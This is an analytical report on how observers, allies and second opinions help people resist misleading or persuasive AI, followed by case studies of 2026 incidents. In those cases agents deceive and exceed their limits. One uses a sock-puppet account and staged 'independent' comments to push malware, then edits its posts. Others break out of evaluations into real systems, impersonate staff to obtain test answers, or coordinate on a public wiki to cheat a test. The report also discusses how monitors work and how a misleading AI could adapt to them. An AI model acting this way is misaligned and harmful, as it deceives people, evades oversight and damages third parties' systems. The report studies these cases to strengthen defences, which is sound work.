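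Unlike Asch's students, someone alone with a chatbot has no other person watching, so embarrassment probably matters less and the AI's apparent expertise matters more. An ally who shares the person's doubts can relieve embarrassment, but a person who believes that the AI knows better needs a reason to think that it doesn't.

### Several AI agents against one person

Experiments with robots gave mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* cites a replication of Asch's experiment in which people did not conform significantly to a group of robots, and a variant in which they did. More recent experiments use conversational agents or panels of AI advisers.

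Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. However many agents there were, they gave the same scripted arguments in the same order, and GPT-4 supplied short replies to what the participant wrote. This is close to a test of one AI posing as several speakers, except that participants knew they were talking to AI agents. The paper reports 94 participants in one passage and 93 in another.

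When the agents disagreed with them, participants who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced a single agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Since the arguments were identical, the number of apparent speakers seems to have made the difference. But the number had a clear effect only on the video-game topic, and five agents were no more persuasive than three. Some participants in the five-agent group moved further away from the agents' position, perhaps because they felt ganged up on. The study had only about 31 people in each group and made several comparisons, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

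Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used questions that had right answers. Their 348 participants in Japan read short profiles and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o worded the explanations for their predictions.

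Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect on whether people switched to the AI's answer than the number of advisers did. Adding advisers did not consistently make people more likely to switch. Each question had only two answers, so when a participant disagreed with two of three AIs, the third had given the same answer as the participant, much like Asch's partner.

| Prediction | Kept a right answer when the panel was wrong: unanimous panel | Same, with one dissenting AI | Switched to the right answer when the panel was right: unanimous panel | Same, with one dissenting AI |
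|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When an AI dissented, people were far more likely to keep their initial answer, whether it was right or wrong, and the two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. On the income task, when participants initially disagreed with the panel's majority, they ended up right 57% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 51% if it was split. There was also no gain from a dissenter on the other two tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomize dissent, and the AIs probably disagreed more on difficult cases, so part of the difference may come from the difficulty of the questions.

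Participants in this experiment reported feeling little pressure, whatever the size of the panel. Some comments suggest that they treated agreement as evidence. One participant wrote that the majority "seemed more correct" after several AIs had contradicted them. Agreement is weak evidence when advisers make the same errors, as language models often do.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that participants in mixed groups of people and AI agents were less willing to adopt wording they took to be AI-generated, but more willing to adopt wording close to the group's norm. As the share of agents rose, the group's wording became more uniform and the pressure to conform grew. Agents that pass as people would presumably avoid the reluctance to adopt AI wording and still benefit from the preference for wording close to the norm.

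No published experiment seems to have tested whether one human dissenter protects a person against a group of AI agents. Studies of an observer or a second adviser beside a single AI are similar, but they do not involve a majority. A suitable experiment would not be hard to run, and could randomly assign people to face three agents alone, with a friend who disagrees with the agents, or with a friend who changes sides halfway through.

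Running the experiment with language models in place of people would probably mislead researchers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) put 12 models under pressure from other models and then gave each an ally. On average the ally made no significant difference, with conformity at 13.3% without one and 14.1% with one. Five of the smaller models conformed more when they had an ally, the reverse of what Asch found in people.

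### Holding a view and being right

Asch could treat independence as a success because he had arranged for the majority to be wrong and his students could see the correct answer for themselves. Neither condition holds when someone suspects an AI system of misbehaving. The agent's explanation may be true, and the bookkeeper may have misread an invoice. A colleague who shares her suspicion would make her more willing to raise it, whether or not it was correct.

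The same mechanism can work against a user's friends and family. If a chatbot tells a man that he is a prophet while all his relatives tell him that he is ill, he is in a minority and the chatbot is his supporting partner. None of these experiments tested this, but a partner who could barely see the lines still helped people resist a majority, so there is little reason to think that a partner has to be right to have this effect. The result with the flattering model in the quarrel experiment also suggests this.

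An ally who wants to do more than encourage the user therefore has to offer something the user can check. The site manager's agreement might persuade the bookkeeper to ring the timber merchant, but it would have had the same effect if the firm had paid only once.

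## Experiments with an observer or second adviser beside the AI

Someone who follows a user's conversation with an AI system can point to specific things in it, such as a request for more access than the task needs. In the experiment closest to this, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), the observer was a second AI that read people's conversations with the first and privately warned them when it detected manipulation. Other experiments gave people a second opinion from another person or had them decide in groups.

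### A second AI that warned the user

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 120 people online and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Each participant made four decisions while talking with an AI. In two of them, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal and tried to steer the participant towards a poor choice. In the other two, it gave honest help. Some participants had the observer for all four decisions, and the rest had none.

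The observer was an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a page of instructions. It read every message but could not see the other AI's private reasoning. After each of that AI's messages, it either sent the participant a short note or stayed silent. It could not block anything, and it never communicated with the AI it was watching.

Participants chose what the misleading AI promoted in 65.4% of cases without the observer and in 30.4% with it. Some would probably have chosen badly without any persuasion, so 65.4% overstates the AI's influence, but the drop of 35 percentage points is a fair measure of the observer's effect.

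| Decision | What the misleading AI wanted | Fall in its success rate with the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three funds to invest in | The fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points |
| Which files a coding agent may open | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points |
| Which strategy to present to a board | The bold plan, despite data suggesting it might pay less | 38 points |
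| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not statistically significant) |

Without an observer, the misleading AI was about as successful in hiring as in the other decisions, so the smaller drop in hiring seems to come from weaker warnings. This makes sense because an honest adviser also talks about a candidate's faults. By contrast, the observer could point out in the file decision that a website project doesn't need access to someone's entire home folder, and in the investment decision it could point to a calculation.

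The figures for single decisions are also very imprecise, because each compares roughly 30 people with 30 others. Wachowiak and colleagues tested whether the misleading AI did better when it knew the participant's personality scores. The differences ranged from 19 points worse in hiring to 20 points better in the board decision, and none was statistically significant. A 19-point drop in hiring could therefore be due to chance, but the true effect could be as large as in the other three decisions.

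The observer also gave false alarms. When the AI was honest, participants with an observer made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. This happened mostly in hiring, where the observer mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates for steering, and in investment, where it treated honest advice about the best average return as suspicious. In the file decision, the harm was smaller than it looks, because participants who refused access usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the agent needed. In the board decision, the observer moved people towards the better choice even when the AI was honest.

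Observers weaker than the misleading AI still helped. The observer in the human study was an older and less capable model than the misleading AI, but Wachowiak and colleagues compared observers of different strengths only in simulations, with AI models acting as users. Across 14 kinds of decision, the misleading AI succeeded 34.7% of the time with no observer, 13.5% with a weak one, 12.8% with a mid-strength one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. Adding a weak observer reduced the misleading AI's success far more than replacing that observer with a stronger one. However, the simulated users followed warnings much more closely than people did, so the simulations may overstate how much weak observers help.

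### What a human observer would do differently

No published experiment seems to have used a person as the observer, so we have to infer how well a human ally would do.

A less capable observer can help, which is the most encouraging result for human allies. The user has to follow the argument, answer it and make a decision, while the observer only has to notice that something is wrong. A person who couldn't out-argue the AI might still notice that it keeps pushing one fund after the user has given good reasons for another.

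It is less clear why the warnings worked. Wachowiak and colleagues say the cause could have been the observer's presence, the alert itself, or the advice it contained. If presence was enough, the effect would resemble Asch's finding that a partner helps people resist a majority even when the partner is wrong, and a friend in the room might work as well as an AI observer, but would also make people resist honest advice. In simulations, the misleading AI's success rate was 23 points lower when the observer explained its concern than when it could only send a fixed warning. This suggests that the warning's content matters, at least to AI models playing users.

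A human ally does not have the same coverage as the machine, which read every message and responded before the user did. The site manager at the building firm sees none of the bookkeeper's exchanges with her agent, and a sister may hear about her brother's chatbot conversations weeks later. People also get tired and have other things to do, and many users would not want a relative reading their conversations.

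On the other hand, a person can look outside the conversation. The observer was instructed to watch for signs such as false urgency, guilt and growing pressure, and to stay silent if a request looked routine. An agent calmly reporting that the accounts are in order shows none of these signs, so the observer might well have missed the double payments for timber that the site manager found by comparing delivery notes with a bank statement. It might also miss a chatbot that agrees with everything the user believes.

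The misleading AI in this experiment was also following instructions to mislead, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes. Both AIs were Google Gemini models. If both made the same mistake, the observer would share the first AI's false belief and have no reason to send a warning.

Perhaps most importantly, the misleading AI never spoke to the observer, a protection that a human ally loses by asking the AI to explain itself.

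### When the warnings are worth their false alarms

Whether an observer is worth having depends on the base rate, meaning how common misleading conversations are among all the conversations it watches. Let p be that share. Let H be the cost of accepting a harmful answer and C the cost of wrongly rejecting a helpful one. The observer prevents harm worth 0.35 × H in each misleading conversation and does damage worth 0.086 × C in each honest one. It breaks even when

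p × 0.35 × H = (1 − p) × 0.086 × C

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p is 0.086 / (0.086 + 0.35), or about 20%, so the observer helps on balance only if more than about one conversation in five is misleading. If accepting a harmful answer is ten times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold falls to about 2.4%.

This leaves out the observer's time, which matters little if the observer is a machine but a lot if it is a person. The last column of the table counts watching one conversation as a tenth as bad as wrongly rejecting one helpful answer.

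| Cost of accepting a harmful answer, relative to rejecting a helpful one | Break-even share of misleading conversations | Break-even share if the observer's time also has a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 43% |
| 10 times | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| 100 times | 0.25% | 0.53% |

Half the conversations in the experiment were misleading. If only 2% were, the observer would prevent about seven harmful decisions in 1,000 conversations and spoil about 84 good ones. This calculation assumes that the observer works equally well however common misleading conversations are, which is doubtful. Users who saw that many false alarms would probably start ignoring the notes, reducing both the damage and the protection.

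The 8.6-point figure is also uncertain because it comes from about 240 conversations with honest AIs. A rough calculation suggests the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to about 17 points. At 17 points, the break-even share would be 33% instead of 20% if both kinds of error are weighted equally. In the simulations, honest AIs lost 14.8 points and misleading ones lost 22.3, which puts the break-even share at 40%.

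Finally, the calculation rests on the assumptions that all mistakes of one kind are equally harmful and that a misleading AI doesn't adapt to being watched. An AI that knew about the observer might avoid putting obvious pressure on the user, or tell the user in advance that the observer is over-cautious.

Nobody knows p for ordinary use, so a family or firm can't use these thresholds to decide whether to have an observer for everything. The thresholds do suggest saving a human observer's time for decisions where a mistake would be very expensive, such as giving an agent access to the firm's bank account.

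### Second opinions from other people

In experiments on second opinions, participants see the AI's recommendation alongside someone else's view. Researchers usually report both over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting its advice when it is right).

Even without a second opinion, people are not very good at telling when an AI is right and when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected about 39% of its wrong recommendations, but also about 28% of its right ones. Because right recommendations were three times as common, overriding the AI introduced a mistake more than twice as often as it corrected one. Anything that only makes people more doubtful will therefore tend to make them reject more right recommendations as well as more wrong ones.

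In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave a recommendation for each review and was right about 15 of them. Some participants also saw the judgement of another worker, who had read the reviews earlier without seeing the AI's answers.

When that worker usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Accuracy did not change significantly because these effects roughly offset each other. In 100 such reviews, participants would make about three fewer mistakes on the 25 where the AI was wrong and nearly five more on the 75 where it was right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this kind of second opinion would start to reduce total harm only when the AI is wrong about 34% of the time. If over-reliance is ten times as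 harmful, the threshold is about 5%.

The second opinions were often wrong. Lu and colleagues' figures imply that the workers who usually agreed with the AI were right about 72% of the reviews, while those who agreed least often were right about only 42%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Yet participants turned away from the AI most when they saw the opinions of this last group. They had no way to know how good the other worker was, and disagreement made them doubt the AI whether or not it was right. Lu and colleagues point out that someone could use hostile second opinions to turn people against a trustworthy AI, as a compromised ally with a rival product to sell might do.

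The observer in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues did about four times as much good as harm, compared with twice as much in the film-review study. One plausible reason is that the observer spoke only when it saw a problem and explained what the problem was, while the film-review participants got a one-word opinion on every review. But the tasks were so different that this comparison is only suggestive.

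In a second experiment with 516 participants, Lu and colleagues told some that the second opinion came from another AI and others that it came from a person. The opinions were the same, and the label made no significant difference to how much people relied on the first AI. This is some reason to think that results with a machine observer could apply to a human one. However, the person was an anonymous stranger, and the label "your brother" might have had a different effect.

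A third experiment, with 336 people, let participants decide when to ask for a second opinion. Only a little over a third of them ever did. Those who asked did so slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right (51% against 47% of reviews in one group), but the difference could be due to chance. Across all participants, having the option to ask still increased under-reliance and did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

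The results were better for 31 people who asked at least once and whose second adviser usually agreed with the AI. They followed 47% of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 61% among similar people who could not ask, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. But these people chose to ask, and Lu and colleagues could match them to others only on characteristics such as age and education, so the benefit might partly reflect other differences between people who ask and people who don't. An ally who waits for the user to ask will also miss most cases, and users who never ask may be those who trust the AI most.

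*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) finds similar effects when the advisers are AIs. Teams of people answered quiz questions with advice from two AIs. When the AIs agreed on the right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 68% on average. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct advice 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one in just over 10% of cases. A second adviser who shares the user's mistake therefore seems to make it much harder to correct. The teams that were best at the quiz were not the best at using the AIs, so a skilled colleague is not necessarily a good judge of when to trust an AI.

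A second opinion might also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba found that confidence usually rose after people received advice, whether it came from one AI or several. In the first film-review experiment, people who saw the opinions of the workers who disagreed most with the AI became more confident in their correct decisions, but their confidence in incorrect ones did not clearly change. A user's confidence after talking to an ally is probably a poor guide to whether the ally helped.

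One possible improvement is to collect people's judgements before anyone sees the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual arrangement, where a person accepts or rejects the AI's recommendation, with a method that combines independent human and AI judgements, and reports that the independent method was more accurate. In the building firm, the bookkeeper could ask the site manager how many loads of timber had arrived before telling him how many the agent had paid for.

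### Groups and individuals

The evidence is mixed on whether people rely on an AI less when they discuss its advice with each other. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), groups and individuals predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with an AI's help. Groups followed the AI more than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Second opinions had the opposite effect in the film-review experiments. When groups did overturn wrong advice, they were more confident in doing so than individuals were.

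*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with logic puzzles. Groups seemed to rely on the AI less than individuals did and to treat it as a minor contributor. Discussion with other people improved performance more than the AI did, although adding the AI to a group still helped. The evidence about reliance comes partly from what participants said about the AI, so it is less direct than a count of how often they followed right and wrong advice.

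The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can do that with a prediction about a stranger's future crimes. A group that disagrees about such a prediction may therefore use the AI to settle it. If this is correct, a meeting about a suspicious AI will help most when someone brings a document that everyone can check. Without one, the discussion could make the group trust the AI more.

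### Whether the ally can be misled too

All of this assumes that the ally is better placed to judge than the user, which may stop being true once the ally talks to the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a human or one of several AI models. The human partners were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, and to motivate them the researchers paid for their preparation time and offered the chance of a £1,000 prize.

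| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

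In the first two experiments, no individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

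The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinions better than the number of accurate claims did.

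People could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. The share of claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the partner had lied or made things up. An ally's impression that an AI is honest is therefore almost no evidence that it is.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading may not help much when an ally has to decide today whether to report something, and the study doesn't show how much the effect would have faded overnight.

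Each conversation had only one persuader, so these results don't show that an AI would beat a friend when both are trying to persuade the same user. The humans were also strangers to the people they were persuading, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that the AI's advantage may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. Most of the topics were policy questions, which a document such as a bank statement can't settle. When evidence like that can settle a dispute, an ally who has it may not need to be more persuasive than the AI.

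Checking can also fail when the evidence is technical. People seem to be poor at detecting sabotaged research, even with an AI's help, according to *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026). Levy and colleagues also found that researchers disagree about how much persuasion would sway the people who oversee AI systems.

An ally might therefore do better to read what the AI has written than to debate with it. Wachowiak and colleagues tested an observer that did this, and it gave useful warnings even though it read every misleading message. If the ally has to question the AI, it seems sensible to ask for one claim at a time and check each one elsewhere before going on. This is an extrapolation from Hackenburg and colleagues, who slowed the AI down but did not test slower readers. Even the slowed AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters were on average.

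## Incident reports: outsiders who noticed AI agents misbehaving

In July 2026 a student in Texas read code that an AI agent had written, publicly disputed the agent's explanation and checked the code himself. He thought he was dealing with a human hacker. Nobody had staged the encounter. Unlike most such incidents, it is documented from both sides, because the messages survived and the organisation running the agent later published its own account.

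### Two accounts against one student

Anyone can read the code of open-source software and suggest changes to it. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes to accept. On the code-sharing site GitHub, a suggested change is called a pull request, and other users can inspect and discuss it before the maintainer decides. If a maintainer accepts a harmful change, it may reach everyone who installs the program, so attackers have good reason to disguise a harmful change as a routine fix.

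Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student, told Reuters in an interview carried by NDTV that more than 20 of his internship applications had failed that summer. He was looking for GitHub projects to help with to improve his CV. In one of them, a network-scanning program called myNetwork, he noticed a pull request that contained hidden malware. He had no role in the project, but he posted a warning on its page.

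The user who had submitted the change, an AI agent, replied that it was harmless. The agent then used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to say the same and press the maintainer to accept the change. In this second comment, which WorkOS reproduces in anonymised form, the agent wrote like an impatient customer, complaining that the crash the change would fix "affects us daily". It also said it had personally reviewed the code and found no malware.

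Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he then ran the code in a sandbox (an environment sealed off from the rest of his computer), asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help assess it, and concluded that he was right. The maintainer eventually agreed and rejected the change.

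Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, puts the sandbox test before the public warning instead of after the replies. Demir may have tested the code more than once. The order matters a little because someone who has seen the malware run has a much better reason to ignore two confident strangers than someone who has only read the code.

### Evidence that anyone could reproduce

If the maintainer had decided by counting opinions, the agent would have won two to one. Asch's experiments suggest that two opponents are enough to make some people give up a correct answer, and Demir nearly doubted his. But the second account added no evidence, because its statement repeated any error in the first account's.

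The agent tried to hide this. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of its reasoning, which includes a plan to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

Demir's evidence was different because anyone with the right skills could run the same code and see what it did. The maintainer didn't need to know whether Demir was honest. This mattered because Demir was as much a stranger to the project as the two accounts were. If Demir had written only "I have a bad feeling about this user", the maintainer would have had to decide which stranger to trust.

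Such evidence can disappear, however. After Demir's warning, the agent altered the code and claimed that the harmful part had been left in by accident after private testing. According to Gooding, it also edited earlier posts and rewrote the record of its changes. Someone who arrived later might have found a harmless-looking proposal and a student making accusations that seemed unfounded. An ally who finds something suspicious in a place that the AI can edit should therefore save a copy before confronting the AI.

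Demir didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. The mistake didn't undermine his check for malware, which didn't depend on who had written the code, but it meant he had no reason to look for and alert an organisation that could shut the agent down.

The second opinion he sought from Claude is harder to assess. The agent was running on Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, which also makes Claude. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to share more errors, so Claude's agreement was probably weaker evidence than an unrelated expert's would have been. Claude was right this time, perhaps because it was examining code and had no task that depended on the code being accepted, but one success is little evidence of how often it would be right.

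Demir didn't have to rely on Claude alone, and that protected him. If Claude had wrongly cleared the code, he could still have pointed to what happened in the sandbox. If he had asked only Claude, a wrong answer might have made him withdraw the warning, because he was already so unsure.

Checking also put Demir at some risk. While he was testing the code, the agent could briefly run commands inside his test environment, although Gooding reports that it neither got out nor obtained any passwords or keys. The result might have been worse on an unprotected laptop. Demir had the training to use a test environment, but most users' friends and relatives do not. Someone without that training would do better to save a copy and pass it to somebody with the right skills.

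The maintainer's decision was easier than Demir's in one respect, because a maintainer who refuses a harmless change can still accept it later, with some delay to the project. A harmful change, once accepted, can affect every user before anyone notices. Maintainers can therefore reasonably refuse a change on credible suspicion, well before there is proof, as long as they don't publicly accuse a real person.

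### How the Institute found out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines what advanced AI models can do, was testing the agent. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the task was to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. The agent searched the public internet and, as Gooding explains, coincidental matches led it to two developers with no connection to the test. It treated their software as a way into the simulated network.

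Demir's warning protected the project but did not reach AISI. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which the agent was using to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the pull request and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so it went on for up to three days before anyone who could stop it knew about it.

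AISI's alert was also partly luck. General monitoring picked up the traffic after the event, and AISI had no system for watching this test as it ran. An agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer, while Demir's accurate description of the malware was on a public page that nobody at AISI had a reason to read.

AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, which covered seven models and two versions of the challenge. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs.

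| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures can't be read as rates of misbehaviour. AISI says the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also influenced each other, because agents left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of good conduct, because models that misbehaved in 5% of runs would still have about a one-in-ten chance of showing no misbehaviour in 44 runs.

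The conditions were also unusual. To find out what the models could do at their most capable, AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In the two most serious runs, according to Gooding, a mistake in the instructions also ruled out the intended way of starting the challenge. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in this set-up attacked real targets.

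That conclusion seems premature. The set-up explains why an agent could reach real people, and the faulty instructions may explain why it searched so widely. But AISI notes that agents in some runs behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. It is still unclear whether the agent understood that it was deceiving real people, since its written reasoning supports both readings, but this made no difference to Demir and the maintainer.

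AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The week before, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5, in a separate test, had published a malicious package directly to a public software library, where no maintainer had to approve it. Gooding reports that the package ran on 15 real systems before the library removed it. Two cases can't establish how much difference human review makes, especially as the attacks differed in other ways, but they suggest that requiring a person's approval before something takes effect protects better than relying on someone to notice it afterwards.

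Platforms can intervene as well. GitHub suspended an account that the agents were using in another run, and an agent appealed the suspension while posing as a human. Like the maintainer, GitHub could block the agent from its own platform but couldn't shut it down.

### Who noticed, and who could stop it

Other incidents in 2026 had the same gap between the people who noticed an agent and the people who controlled it, though the gap lasted longer in some than in others.

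**Hugging Face.** On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an intrusion it had detected earlier that week. The intruder had spread through several groups of computers over a weekend. An AI-based monitoring system picked out signs of the intrusion from routine activity, and staff then closed the route in, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to the police. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

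Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system was behind the attack but not which model it was using or who was running it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still referred to an unidentified agent system on 20 July. On 21 July, according to the dates in SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI said that the agents were its own and had broken out of an evaluation.

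According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by Platformer, agents also gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI between 13 and 19 July. By 16 July, Hugging Face had removed the intruder from its systems and publicly disclosed the intrusion. A faster way to find the operator might have shortened this period, but OpenAI has published too little about those days for outsiders to be sure.

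Hugging Face also had difficulty getting help from other AI systems. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack commands because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. Anyone who plans to use an AI to check on another should find out beforehand whether it will analyse the evidence.

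**Epoch AI.** Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. In October, the company Trajectory Labs was studying how agents behave when a task is impossible. It told the agents to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist, and to never give up. AndreyEx, in a second-hand summary of both organisations' accounts, reports that about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website on 20 October.

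Epoch's staff noticed the traffic and opened an "agent hotline" where the agents could write to them. In three hours they received 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a decoy they had set up on the site. Some senders claimed to be Epoch employees, and others claimed to be engineers or auditors who needed the test data.

The hotline solved a problem that had caught Demir out. Because only agents had been invited to use it, staff could assume that any message came from an AI, whatever name it was signed with. The messages also showed what the agents were trying to get. The risk is that a persuasive system can contact the people guarding the data directly, so it would be wise for the staff who read the messages not to have the power to grant the requests in them.

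Trajectory Labs discovered the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and it told Epoch the next morning. The two agreed to move the tests to a copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy, found the real site and connected to it again. By then Epoch knew whom to tell and reported such visits directly to the researchers. From 26 October Epoch knowingly took part in further tests, in which the agents sent another 65,000 requests to the copy.

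Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs has since admitted it should have asked Epoch's permission at the start. It is encouraging that the two organisations were in touch within a day, but this did not stop the agents from getting back to the real site two days later, because the barriers around them were too weak.

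The case that took longest to become public involved a little-used German wiki that anyone could edit. Thousands of agents, which researchers believe were OpenAI's, had been using it as a message board to share answers to a timed test. SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator found the messages in June and started deleting them, and that the agents responded by creating backup pages. Reuters made the incident public in early September.

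It is unclear whether the moderator told anyone outside the site, or would have known whom to tell. OpenAI employees began visiting the wiki after the activity had stopped, so the company seems to have found out somehow before the story became public. The moderator noticed the misbehavior and acted at once, but could only delete pages, and the agents could write new ones faster.

| Incident | Who noticed first | When someone able to stop the agents knew | Who acted |
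|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, July | Demir, a student with no role in the project | Up to three days after the activity began, through AISI's own alert | The maintainer refused the change, and AISI stopped the agents |
| Hugging Face, July | The company's AI-based monitoring, then its staff | OpenAI identified its agents publicly five days after Hugging Face's disclosure | Hugging Face secured its own systems, before anyone had named the operator |
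| Epoch AI, October | Epoch's staff | By the next morning, from Trajectory Labs' own transcripts | Epoch opened a hotline, and the two organisations moved the tests |
| German wiki, June | A moderator | Unknown | The moderator deleted the messages |

The first person to notice did not know who was running the agents in any of these cases. Demir could read the malicious code and Hugging Face could reconstruct thousands of the intruder's actions, but neither could tell from this whom to contact. Epoch learned which model was involved only from Trajectory Labs, and says it has not been able to confirm this independently.

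Sometimes the operator stays hidden even after the victim has published everything he knows. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is a maintainer's account of an agent that attacked his reputation online after he refused its code. He did not know who owned the agent, and when the owner eventually came forward, it was anonymously. Unlike Demir, this maintainer was attacked personally, and fear of similar attacks might well make other maintainers less willing to refuse an agent's code.

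Outsiders would be more useful if agents carried a label identifying their operator, or if there were a well-known address for reports. Neither would help against an operator who wanted to stay hidden. But AISI, OpenAI and Trajectory Labs all had an interest in stopping their agents, and an outsider could have told them where to look.

### What the reports leave out

Many incidents probably go unnoticed. Within hours of the first report on the German wiki, an independent researcher was finding other sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes traces of the agents in a log on a Vanderbilt University statistics page. Nobody had been looking for this evidence, although it was public.

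Reviews of old records can recover some of the missing cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. AISI has scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. These reviews can work even if no outsider noticed anything, but they depend on an organisation keeping its records, searching them well and publishing what it finds.

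The results of such reviews are also hard to combine. Anthropic found about one incident per 47,000 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12. Most of the difference probably comes from what the agents were doing and what each organisation counted. Neither figure is a base rate for ordinary use, where agents have different tasks and their safety filters are usually on.

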